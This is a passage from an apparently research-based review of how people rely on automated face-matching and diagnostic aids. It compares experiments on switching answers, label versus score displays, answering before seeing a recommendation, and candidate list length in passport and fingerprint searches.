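Hua's volunteers were right on 73.9% of the first answers they called "definitely". For these answers, the probability that the volunteer is right and the aid wrong is 0.739 × 0.077 = 0.057, and the probability that the aid is right and the volunteer wrong is 0.923 × 0.261 = 0.241. The aid is therefore right in 0.241 / 0.298 = 81% of disagreements. The figure is 87% for "probably", which matches the odds of roughly 7 to 1 worked out earlier, and 90% for "guess". On average, overriding the aid was not justified at any level of confidence, yet people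 who had answered "definitely" kept their answer about three times in four.

The volunteers were right to switch less often when they felt surer, because their confidence did predict their accuracy, though much less well than they supposed. This is true on average, but a volunteer whose "definitely" is right 95% of the time should keep that answer when this aid disagrees.

Some errors can be worse than others. Suppose a checker has answered "definitely different" and the aid recommends "same". The checker has about a 19% chance of being right, so accepting the traveller is the better choice if all errors are equally bad. But if letting an impostor through is more than about four times as bad as a needless second check (81/19), the checker should ask for the second check.

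The values of p and q must also fit the kind of case being decided. Suppose an algorithm rejects 1.08% of true matches, as the Iris ID entry did in the NIST tests, and one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor. Among 10,000 travellers, it refuses about 108 genuine ones and the one impostor. It is right on about 99% of travellers, but q is only about 1% when it refuses someone. An officer who sees a refusal and thinks the faces match should therefore usually keep that answer. Hua's volunteers faced no such imbalance, since half of their pairs showed the same person.

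### What shared errors change

People and software often find the same pairs difficult, so their errors are not independent. If both are wrong on a share e of the pairs, the first answer alone is right on 1 − q − e of them and the recommendation alone on 1 − p − e. Because e is subtracted from both, the comparison still depends only on whether p is larger than q.

Shared errors raise the odds that a good aid is right when it disagrees with a person. They reduce the number of disagreements in which the aid is right and the number in which the person is right by the same amount. With a good aid, the second number is smaller, so it falls by a larger proportion. If Hua's volunteers and aid had erred independently, the aid would have been right in 86% of all disagreements. By the estimated counts, it was right in 90% (3,063 of 3,408), because the six pairs it got wrong were also hard for people.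 Volunteers were right 67% of the time on the other pairs but only 45% of the time on these six, which is slightly worse than guessing.

So shared errors strengthen the case for following a good aid when it disagrees with a person, but they also limit how many of the aid's errors people can catch. Volunteers would have caught only 45% of the aid's errors even if they had never followed a wrong recommendation. Because some switched to the aid's wrong answer, they caught about 27%.

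The researchers put the aid's errors on pairs with scores near the threshold, so the experiment fixed in advance how much the errors overlap, and it probably overstates the overlap in ordinary use. If an aid failed mainly because of a scarf or a bad camera angle, people could see its errors more easily.

### Harder images

People should rely on an aid more when a task becomes harder for them, provided that it does not become equally hard for the aid. In several experiments, people did rely on the aid more, but with little regard for whether its accuracy justified this.

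Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, showed people 12 pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by an algorithm. The labels were random and right half the time. People saw the label together with the faces and gave only one answer, so the study can measure how far the label shifted their criterion for judging two faces to be the same person, but not how often they changed a first answer.

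In the first study, with 150 people, the criterion differed by 0.21 between the two labels when both faces were bare, and by 0.45 when a digital mask covered the lower half of one face. Most of this increase came from pairs of different people. With masks, people called such a pair "same" 13% of the time under the label "different people" and 33% under "same person", compared with 16% and 21% without masks. The masks cut accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people reported the same average confidence.

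In a second study, with 497 people, those who saw masked faces also read that the algorithm was right 65% or 95% of the time. Both figures were false. The criterion shifts were 0.16 and 0.25, smaller than the 0.45 among people who had read nothing about accuracy, though only the 0.16 was significantly smaller. Barragan and colleagues suggest that people assume an algorithm is highly accurate until they learn otherwise. The comparison is between two separate studies, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment with all the groups would be. It suggests that people who cannot see enough of a face can become less likely to follow a label after reading even a modest accuracy figure.

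Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, collected first answers. People judged 30 face pairs from either a normal or a hard set, saw a recommendation with a similarity score, and could then revise their answers. The aid used two real networks, and the researchers reversed the scores on some face pairs to lower its accuracy to 95%, 50% or 5%. Each row of the table shows a separate group of 20 people.

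| Pairs | Aid's accuracy | First answers right | Final choices right |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| normal | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| normal | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| hard | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

The good aid helped by a similar amount on normal and hard pairs. The very bad aid, which was right 5% of the time, did little harm on normal pairs but a great deal on hard ones. If people's errors were independent of the aid's, about 61% of the normal pairs judged with this aid had a right first answer and a wrong recommendation (0.64 × 0.95). If few people also switched from a wrong answer to a right one, people gave up roughly one in twenty of those right answers on normal pairs and about three in ten on hard pairs. In a survey afterwards, people who had judged hard pairs rated the bad aids about as useful as the good one, while those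 who had judged normal pairs noticed the difference.

The paper's own measure of influence is harder to interpret because it counts any revision as negative influence if the first answer was already close to the recommendation, even when the revision moves closer. Someone who changes "probably yes" to "yes" after seeing a score of 0.97 gets the lowest possible value, −1. That may be why the measure is close to zero (0.01) for the 95% aid on normal pairs, even though accuracy rose by nine points.

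The results also call for caution because each group had only 20 people, whose accuracy varied widely, and because 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 80%, as much as the best group. Still, the drop from 54% to 38% is large, and it came from an aid that was wrong on nearly every pair.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues gave some people an aid whose accuracy fell during the session from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. People's accuracy on normal pairs fell from 71% to 67% when they were not told about the changes, and from 70% to 69% when they were notified of each one. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people keep following an aid after seeing it do well.

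### Confidence in the first answer

Hua's volunteers switched less when they felt more confident, and the same pattern appears with pictures other than faces. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw a real aid's answer and could then revise their own.

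In the 206 disagreements analysed, students switched to the aid's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%, after allowing for whether the student and the aid had been right. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact, on a small sample, but the rates are close to those estimated from Hua's data, where people switched in 72% of all disagreements in which they had guessed and 26% of those in which they had answered "definitely".

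With eight options, the student and the aid can both be wrong, but those cases don't favour either answer, so the rule about p and q still applies. However, q is hard to know here. Students read that the aid was about 76% accurate, but that figure covered two systems. One was a specialised network that scored 87.9% on its test puzzles, and the other was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older general-purpose model that solved 10 of 16. Percentages in the paper's appendix imply that the aid was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements. Students who kept a confident answer may often have been right to do so, and Cohen and colleagues say that resisting the aid doesn't prove good or bad judgement.

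An accuracy figure helps people apply the rule only if it describes the aid they are using on the kind of cases they are judging. They also need to know their own accuracy on those cases, and how certain they feel is a poor substitute. Hua's volunteers were right 73.9% of the time when they answered "definitely", and masks made Barragan's reviewers much less accurate, though they felt no less certain.

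### When the aid agrees

Recommendations also change how sure people are, even when they keep the same answer. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people rated the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the true weight. The average rating rose from 71 to 80 out of 100 after advice from "an algorithm" and from 71 to 75 after the same advice from "people". Hua's volunteers rated 34.2% of their first answers and 44.4% of their final choices as "definitely". They were much more likely to become surer after the aid agreed with them.

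Much of that extra confidence is justified. Volunteers are normally right about two times in three, but when the aid's recommendation matched their first answer, that answer was right in an estimated 6,225 of 6,654 trials, or 93.6%.

A supervisor can judge whether the human check adds anything by comparing it with the aid alone, which was right 92.3% of the time. When a volunteer agreed with the aid, accuracy was little more than one percentage point higher. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 96%. In more than half of the aid's errors (429 of 774), the volunteer had already made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation, so both the volunteer and the supervisor would have seen two matching answers and no reason to look again.

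## Should the recommendation come before or after the first answer?

Hua's volunteers all gave a first answer before they saw the recommendation, so their results can't show whether they would have done better seeing it from the start. There is a plausible case for either order.

People who see an answer early tend to form their own judgement around it, which psychologists call anchoring. A checker who reads "same person" above two faces may look for resemblances, find a few and stop looking. The final choice then adds little to the recommendation. If the checker answers before seeing the recommendation, that first answer is separate evidence about the images. If the two conflict, the checker knows that one of them is wrong and has a reason to look again.

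People who commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation may stick to a mistake, as a witness may stick to an earlier identification. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) attribute this reluctance to change to sunk costs, confirmation bias and the discomfort of contradicting oneself. They also cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, who found that people regret reversed decisions more, even though reversing improves their results. Reopening a finished case also takes effort.

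If either argument is right, people who answer first will follow the aid less often. They should then accept fewer wrong recommendations but also make fewer useful corrections. A fair comparison of the two orders therefore needs separate results for right and wrong recommendations.

### Labels shown with the faces

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments with 30 students each. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, each with a coloured label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were simulated, and in the first two experiments 60% were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows the share of right answers.

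| Instruction | Pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore the labels | same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| ignore the labels | different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| check each pair | same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| check each pair | different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even students who tried to ignore the labels did worse when the label was wrong. Students who were checking the labels missed about half of the different-people pairs labelled "same", the error that lets an impostor through.

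In the third experiment, the researchers built up students' trust by showing no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs and telling students after each of the first 70 whether they had been right. Over the last 70 pairs, accuracy on same-person pairs was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, and accuracy on different-people pairs was 39 points lower. The 39-point difference is weak evidence because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that block.

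None of the students worked without labels, so the experiments can't show whether having labels helped or harmed overall. The "unresolved" pairs are a poor substitute for pairs without labels, because students may have looked harder at a pair that the system had apparently failed on, or assumed that it was difficult. Still, students in the checking experiment were right on about 79% of the pairs labelled "same" or "different" and 74% of the unresolved ones, which suggests the labels helped on balance. However, answering "same" every time would have scored 93%, because 195 of the 210 pairs showed the same person.

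*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) included an unaided group. In the study, 376 volunteers saw 12 hard pairs of faces on paper and rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers excluded 33 people who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. Of the rest, 120 had seen no labels, 120 had seen labels attributed to a person and 103 had seen labels attributed to a computer. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the people who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so the simulated labels were useless as evidence, though the volunteers didn't know this.

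Accuracy was 75% without labels, 74% with "human" labels and 73% with "computer" labels, differences small enough to be due to chance. The labels still shifted volunteers' answers, by almost the same amount whether they were attributed to a human or a computer. Volunteers called 72% of same-person pairs "same" when the label said "same" and 66% when it said "different". For pairs of different people, the figures were 25% and 17%.

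Fysh and Bindemann suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, sensitivity (d') should fall. If labels only make people more willing to give one answer, only the criterion (c) should change. The next table gives both measures. Howard and colleagues published their values, and the values for Fysh and Bindemann are calculated from the percentages above, such as H = 0.85 and F = 0.52 for the checking group's "same" labels.

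| Experiment | Label | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore | "same" | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore | "unresolved" | 1.04 | −0.19 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore | "different" | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check | "same" | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check | "unresolved" | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check | "different" | 0.94 | 0.06 |
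| Howard and colleagues | "same" | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| Howard and colleagues | none | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| Howard and colleagues | "different" | 1.38 | 0.27 |

In all three experiments, the criterion moved towards the label and sensitivity changed little. A small loss of sensitivity is still possible. In Howard and colleagues' study, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity were 1.09 to 1.38 with "same" labels and 1.24 to 1.55 with no labels, and Fysh and Bindemann's figures depend on a handful of pairs per student that showed different people. But neither study gives much support to the idea that people stop looking at the faces once they have a label.

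Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on their scale. That is true near the middle of the scale, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step.

A moved criterion isn't a fault in itself. Someone with a useful label ought to lean towards it, and signal detection theory gives the amount. If a label is right with probability q on both kinds of pair, the gap between the criterion under "different" and the criterion under "same" that produces the most right answers is

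best gap in c = 2 ln[q / (1 − q)] / d'

When Fysh and Bindemann's labels gave an answer, they were right three times in four. At that accuracy, and with a d' of about 1, the best gap is 2.2. The students who checked the labels had a gap of only 0.60, so they followed the labels far too little, even though they accepted many wrong ones. Howard's labels were right half the time, so the best gap was zero, and the volunteers, with a gap of 0.22, followed them too much.

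### Comparing the two orders

Neither study had a group that answered first, so their results don't show whether a different order would have helped. Fogliato and colleagues, whose 2022 study tested professionals, mention two earlier comparisons of order with lay people. Green and Chen found marginal gains from answering first, while Fogliato's own team found no difference.

Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. They used a real aid that averaged the output of eight neural networks. It was right on 94% of findings and displayed a red flag if its confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags and confidence scores with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, clicked a button to see the aid's output and could then revise their diagnoses.

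The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. They changed about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the aid, whereas Hua's volunteers switched in roughly half of their disagreements. The radiologists' final diagnoses were therefore close to what they would have submitted without the aid.

Flags had more effect when radiologists saw them from the start. They then reported 71% of flagged findings, compared with 65% when they answered first. The flag itself seems to have caused the difference, because the difference was largest around the 60% cut-off, where the aid's evidence barely changes. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20% of findings that the aid scored at 55 to 59% and 48% of those it scored at 60 to 65%. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%.

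For the findings on which experts agree most, Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. When the aid was right, accuracy was 96% for people who saw its recommendation at once and 94% for people who answered before seeing it. When the aid was wrong, accuracy was 62% for those who saw it at once and 66% for those who answered first. Both differences are in the direction that anchoring and commitment predict, but they are small relative to their margins of error, especially as one group had only eight people. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the recommendation at once and 90% for those who answered first.

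Requests for second opinions suggest that radiologists who saw the flags at once did not simply give in to them. When they reported a finding that the aid hadn't flagged, they asked for a colleague's view 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the answer-first group. For critical findings, the shares were 22% and 9%. These rates varied a great deal between individuals. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, so there was no sign that seeing the flags at once shortened the inspection.

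Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a much larger effect when the recommendation was wrong. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In two designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three others, people had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats these as separate ways of timing advice. But Buçinca's team mostly reported the three together and found no significant differences between them, so the results can't show how much answering first contributed.

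When the aid was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 27% of the time with the three slower designs. People with no aid picked correctly 49% of the time on the same meals. Over all meals, accuracy was almost equal, at 56% with the immediate suggestion and 57% with the slower designs. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that when the aid was right, accuracy was about 72% with the immediate suggestion and 67% with the slower designs.

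The slower designs made people less likely to follow the suggestion overall, but also somewhat better at choosing when to follow it. People who saw the suggestion at once followed it 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. People using the slower designs followed it 67% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, a gap of 19 points.

People may not like the designs that protect them from wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues report that people put less trust in the designs with which they did better on wrong suggestions, and liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists rated the aid useful on 36% of X-rays when they saw its recommendation at once and 17% when they answered first, although that difference could be due to chance. A radiologist who is asked to go back over a case they have just finished will probably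 find the aid a nuisance and may stop using it.

### When answering first makes people follow the aid more

Two comparisons with faces do not fit the expected pattern. One comes from Hua's unpublished honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure* (2023), which tested the answer-first procedure before applying it to timed trials. Seventy-four people answered first, saw the recommendation of a simulated aid that was right on 95% of pairs, and answered again. Another 74 saw the recommendation with the faces.

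Hua expected people who answered first to resist wrong recommendations better. Instead, they were right on 64.5% of the pairs that the aid got wrong, compared with 68.2% for people who saw the recommendation immediately. Overall accuracy was similar. The gap of under four points could easily be due to chance, because people in the answer-first group saw only four wrong recommendations each, and those in the other group apparently saw only two. The second group also came from a different study, so people were not randomly assigned to the two procedures, and other differences between the groups may have affected the result. The comparison is weak evidence against a large benefit from answering first, but it is not evidence that answering first does harm.

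In the other comparison, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people each judged 40 pairs of faces without help, 40 with a recommendation beside the faces, and 40 with an answer-first procedure. The aid was a real, openly available network that was right on 92.5% of pairs. People knew that it could be wrong but not how often. In the answer-first procedure, they saw the recommendation only if it contradicted their first answer, and then answered again.

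Final choices were right on 93.2% of pairs with the answer-first procedure. The published error rates imply 92.3% with the recommendation shown at once, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same rates allow a split by whether the aid was right:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any recommendation | 89.4% | 74.4% |
| Final choice, recommendation shown at once | 94.0% | 71.7% |
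| Final choice, after answering first | 95.7% | 62.4% |

In the study by Kokje's team, answering first helped when the aid was right and hurt when it was wrong, the opposite of what Fogliato and Buçinca found. The team found this reversal statistically significant, even though each person saw only three wrong recommendations per arrangement.

Kokje and colleagues attribute the poor result on wrong recommendations to shared errors. In about 26% of those cases, the person's first answer had the same error as the recommendation, so no recommendation appeared to prompt a second look. When they leave these cases out, the answer-first procedure does better than showing the recommendation at once. But that comparison is unfair because it removes people's own mistakes from one procedure but leaves them in the other. People who saw the recommendation at once must have found the same pairs just as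 hard.

People seem instead to have followed the aid more when it contradicted an answer they had already given than when they saw its recommendation from the start. On the pairs in the first row of the table, people working alone would have been wrong about 26% of the time. When they saw the wrong recommendation from the start, they were wrong on 28%, so anchoring did almost no harm. When they answered first, they were wrong on 38%, because they gave up 16% of their right answers after the aid contradicted them. They also switched 59% of the time when the aid disagreed with their first answer and was right.

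One possible reason is that this aid showed a message only when its answer differed from the person's. An occasional message is hard to overlook, and people may treat it as an alarm even after reading, as these people had, that a contradiction doesn't mean they are wrong. Fogliato's radiologists saw the aid's verdict on all 33 findings, most of them uneventful, and had to look for the conflicts themselves. Nobody has separated the effect of showing only disagreements from the effect of order in these experiments, so it would be rash to credit the order alone.

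The volunteers were also far better than Hua's at choosing when to switch. They switched 59% of the time when the recommendation was right and 16% when it was wrong, which gives a d' for switching of about 1.2, compared with about 0.24 for the 129 volunteers in Hua's 2025 experiment. The task was easier, since their first answers were right on 88% of pairs, and they could see most of the errors.

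Kokje's team also tested letting people choose whether to see the recommendation. The 80 people in that experiment asked for it on 26.5% of pairs. Compared with having the recommendation always in view, they did slightly worse when the aid was right, somewhat better when it was wrong, and about equally well overall. They were more likely to follow a recommendation they had asked for, presumably because they asked about the pairs they were unsure of.

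### At what accuracy does answering first pay?

Suppose that answering first lowers accuracy by L points when the aid is right and raises it by G points when the aid is wrong. If the aid is right with probability q, answering first produces more right answers overall when

(1 − q) × G > q × L

which is the same as

q < G / (G + L)

For Fogliato's radiologists, L is 2 and G is 4, so answering first helps only if the aid is right less than 4/6 = 67% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the other experiments that report enough data. In Kokje's experiment the signs are reversed, so answering first helps only if the aid's accuracy is above the break-even point.

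| Experiment | Aid's accuracy | Aid right: at once / answer first | Aid wrong: at once / answer first | Answering first pays if the aid's accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 94% | 96% / 94% | 62% / 66% | below 67% |
| Buçinca and colleagues (three slower designs) | 75% | 72% / 67% | 8% / 27% | below 79% |
| Kokje and colleagues | 92.5% | 94.0% / 95.7% | 71.7% / 62.4% | above 85% |

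These break-even points are rough, and Fogliato's margins of error are so wide that its break-even point could be almost anything. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse aid, but they would probably notice the difference and adjust. Still, the first two rows show why designs that clearly reduce over-reliance so often fail to improve overall accuracy. When an aid is accurate, most of its recommendations are right, so a design that makes people less reliant on it can prevent few errors and may lead them to reject many correct recommendations.

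The trade-off can also be calculated from switch rates, which makes it easier to apply to a new task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the use of advice with two quantities, how well people tell right advice from wrong and how ready they are to accept advice at all. Suppose answering first changes only their readiness, so that in cases where they would have disagreed with the aid, they follow right and wrong recommendations less often by the same number of percentage points. Each recommendation they no longer follow is a lost correction if the aid was right and an avoided error if it was wrong. Answering first therefore helps only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. As the previous section showed, that means the person must be more accurate than the aid, and such a person has little use for it.

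With a better aid, answering first has to make people more selective as well. Let a be the fall in the switch rate for right recommendations and b the fall for wrong ones. Answering first pays if

b / a > (disagreements in which the aid is right) / (disagreements in which the aid is wrong)

If the person and the aid make their errors independently, the right-hand side is the aid's odds of being right divided by the person's. For a person who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the requirement rises steeply:

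| Aid's accuracy | b must be more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 × a |
| 90% | 2.25 × a |
| 95% | 4.75 × a |
| 99% | 24.75 × a |

In the experiment with 129 volunteers that Hua and colleagues published in 2025, the aid was right in an estimated 3,063 of 3,408 disagreements, about nine times as often as it was wrong. To raise accuracy there, a procedure would have had to reduce switching to wrong recommendations by about nine percentage points for every point by which it reduced switching to right ones. Among the experiments above, Buçinca's slower designs came closest to that ratio. With them, people followed wrong suggestions 16 points less often and right ones 5 points less often, a ratio of about three to one, but the comparison is rough because those figures cover all suggestions, not only disagreements. When an aid is much more accurate than its users, then, answering first is unlikely to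 increase the number of right answers by making people more cautious. If it helps, it will be by drawing attention to disagreements and leading to more corrections, as it seems to have done for Kokje's volunteers.

Some errors may do more harm than others. At 94% accuracy and with Fogliato's rates, showing the recommendation at once gains 1.88 right answers per 100 findings when the aid is right (0.94 × 2) and loses 0.24 when it is wrong (0.06 × 4). Answering first would be better if an error caused by a wrong recommendation did about eight times as much harm as a missed correction. This could be true at a border, where a wrong "same" can let an impostor through.

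At a passport gate, though, the officer is called when the gate refuses a traveller, and so knows the recommendation before giving a first answer. To get independent first answers, a border agency would have to send the officer some travellers the gate had accepted as well, without saying which ones it had refused.

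## What the recommendation should look like: label, score or ranked list

A passport gate that refuses a traveller gives the officer a label. The gate's software also has a similarity score, which the screen could display. With the threshold of 0.4 that Hua's team used, a pair that scores 0.42 and a pair that scores 0.84 both get the label "same", so an officer who sees only labels can't tell that the first is much more likely to be an error.

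### One pair of faces

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, compared a similarity score with a simple label. They recruited Londoners online and showed each one 160 pairs of men's faces, of which only 16 (10%) showed different people. Volunteers rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw it again with the aid's recommendation and rated it a second time. The recommendation was a similarity score in one experiment (54 people) and only "match" or "mismatch" in another (56 people). The aid was a real network with no planted errors. It was right on all 160 pairs, and volunteers knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier ones.

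The network's raw scores ran from −0.1 to 1 with a threshold of 0.3, so the researchers rescaled them to put the threshold at 0.5. A raw score of 0.1 became 0.25, and a raw score of 0.65 became 0.75. They thought people would find the new scale easier to understand but did not test this. People could easily mistake a score of 0.75 for a 75% chance of a match.

The recommendations improved sensitivity (d') by about the same amount with either display. Nobody in either group got every pair right, though anyone could have by following every recommendation.

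The two groups differed in their criterion: people who saw labels were more inclined to answer "match", so they accepted more pairs that showed different people. This bias was already present in their first answers, before they saw the recommendation for that pair. It was strong within the first 40 pairs and levelled off about halfway through the session. After dozens of "match" labels, people had apparently come to expect another. An answer-first procedure therefore prevents the recommendation for a pair from influencing the first answer, but earlier recommendations can still influence it.

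The labels may not have caused the lean towards "match". In a third experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without an aid or any mention of one. Their criterion did not differ significantly from the label group's, while the score group leaned less towards "match" than this unaided group. So people may lean towards "match" whenever mismatches are rare, and scores may reduce that tendency. The comparison is imperfect because the three groups took part in separate experiments, and the unaided group had already rated every pair for similarity.

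The displays also affected confidence. People who saw scores became much surer of their answer when the score was far from the threshold, but only a little surer when it was close. People who saw labels became surer by about the same amount on every pair, which Mueller and colleagues call over-confidence on the hard pairs. It did no harm in their experiment because the aid was right on those pairs too. An aid that sometimes fails will fail mostly near the threshold, where people who see labels would be too sure of their answers.

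Carragher and Hancock had earlier found no benefit from adding a score to the label, but their volunteers could answer only "same" or "different", so their answers could not show a change in confidence.

A score can still be useful to someone who has looked at the faces carefully, because it carries some information that people don't get from the images. In the third experiment, people's ratings of how alike the faces looked agreed only moderately with the software's scores, with a correlation of 0.54 for pairs of the same person and 0.43 for the 16 pairs of different people.

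Showing a score next to the label doesn't remove the label's influence. The radiologists in Fogliato's study saw both, and the red flag still swayed them. A designer who wants people to use the score should therefore consider leaving out the label, or adding a middle category such as "unclear" for scores near the threshold.

### Why rare mismatches matter

Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatches when 50% of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when 10% were. Mismatches at a border are much rarer than 10%.

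Suppose 10,000 travellers pass an officer whose sensitivity is 1.5, and 10 of the travellers are impostors. The table shows what happens if the officer leans slightly (c = −0.2) or more strongly (c = −0.5) towards "same".

| | c = −0.2 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine travellers stopped, out of 9,990 | 1,710 | 1,060 |
| Impostors accepted, out of 10 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Right answers at this border | 82.9% | 89.4% |
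| Right answers in a test where half are impostors | 76.9% | 74.7% |

The stronger lean spares about 650 genuine travellers a needless stop and lets in about one more impostor. The officer gets many more answers right overall, so a supervisor who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement. But the change is for the worse if the agency considers one accepted impostor worse than about 600 needless stops.

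The last row shows why a laboratory test with equal numbers of matches and mismatches can mislead. The same change in criterion lowers accuracy in the laboratory but raises it at the border. The tester should apply the two error rates from the laboratory to the real mix of travellers. The resulting estimate may still be too optimistic, because people miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare.

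An officer who can see scores can vary how closely they check each traveller, quickly accepting a pair that scores far above the threshold and looking longer at one just above it.

### Eight faces from a million passports

Designers have more to decide about the display for a database search. In an October 2025 report, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) lists the threshold and the number of faces returned as the two usual settings. Designers must also choose the order of the faces and what to show beside them.

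White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from commercial software that the Australian passport office used to catch applicants who already held a passport under another name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces in each list so that participants could not use the order as a clue.

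In the first experiment, 36 students each looked at 300 lists and decided whether the applicant was there and, if so, which face it was. They were right on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. In a second experiment with an 18-second limit, White and colleagues compared 48 untrained people with passport staff who used such lists at work. The untrained people were right on 47.6% of lists, 24 reviewing officers on 48.1% and seven specialist examiners on 69.1%.

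*Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (White, 2018) reports that people chose the wrong person 40% of the time. Anyone who had answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%, because half of the lists did not contain the applicant. That isn't a reason to stop checking, since someone who always gave that answer would catch no fraud.

In an older study that White's team describes, people made fewer errors. Volunteers looked for a target among ten faces chosen by hand and were wrong about 30% of the time. Ageing is one reason for the difference, since the older study used photographs taken minutes apart, while the two passport photographs of an adult were almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why people also did so badly on lists without the applicant. White and colleagues attribute this to the size of the database. The more faces the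 software can search, the more closely the eight best-matching strangers will resemble the applicant, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

Rare targets also cause trouble in a search for duplicate passports, where the rare event is a match rather than a mismatch, as it is at the border gate. White's team cites an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If reviewers picked a face from about half of the lists that did not contain the applicant, as people did in these experiments, 400 applications would produce about 200 false alarms and at most one real discovery. Reviewers who see so few true matches at work must choose a face much less often, and they probably miss more true matches as a result. White and colleagues suggest that agencies insert known matches into the daily lists to find out whether they do.

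### How long the list should be

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of the list in one experiment with inexperienced reviewers and another with experienced ones. Both groups found fewer of the true matches, picked more wrong faces, took longer and felt less confident with lists of 100 faces. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who had searched without success often ended up guessing.

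Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one stranger in 100 and judges each face separately. The reviewer will pick a stranger from 8% of eight-face lists (1 − 0.99⁸), 40% of 50-face lists and 63% of 100-face lists. The real increase is probably less steep, because faces further down a ranked list look less like the target.

A longer list does have one advantage, which is that it is more likely to include the right person. The chance of finding someone is

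chance that the list includes the person × chance that the reviewer then picks the right face

If a list of eight faces includes the right person in 90% of searches and the reviewer then picks that person 60% of the time, the search finds 54% of the people sought who are in the database. If a list of 100 faces would include the right person in 95% of searches, it is better only if the reviewer still succeeds at least 57% of the time (0.54 / 0.95), and this leaves out the extra false alarms. An agency can work out how often the list includes the right person from the software alone, but it has to test its own staff to learn how often they pick that person.

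### First place on the list

Fingerprint examiners have worked with ranked lists for longer than face reviewers, and the best experiment on candidate order comes from their field. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know about the study. An AFIS (Automated Fingerprint Identification System) searches a database for prints resembling a mark from a crime scene.

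The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and used a real algorithm to produce lists of 10 or 20 candidates. For each mark, most examiners received a list without the matching print, as they usually would in real work. The others received a list with the match at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. Each examiner had to compare the mark with every print on the list and declare an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, making 2,400 comparisons per person.

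Whether examiners missed the matching print depended on its position in the list, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they identified a wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even when the list included the right print further down. In two further experiments, the researchers also altered the scores and found that the matching print's score did not affect examiners.

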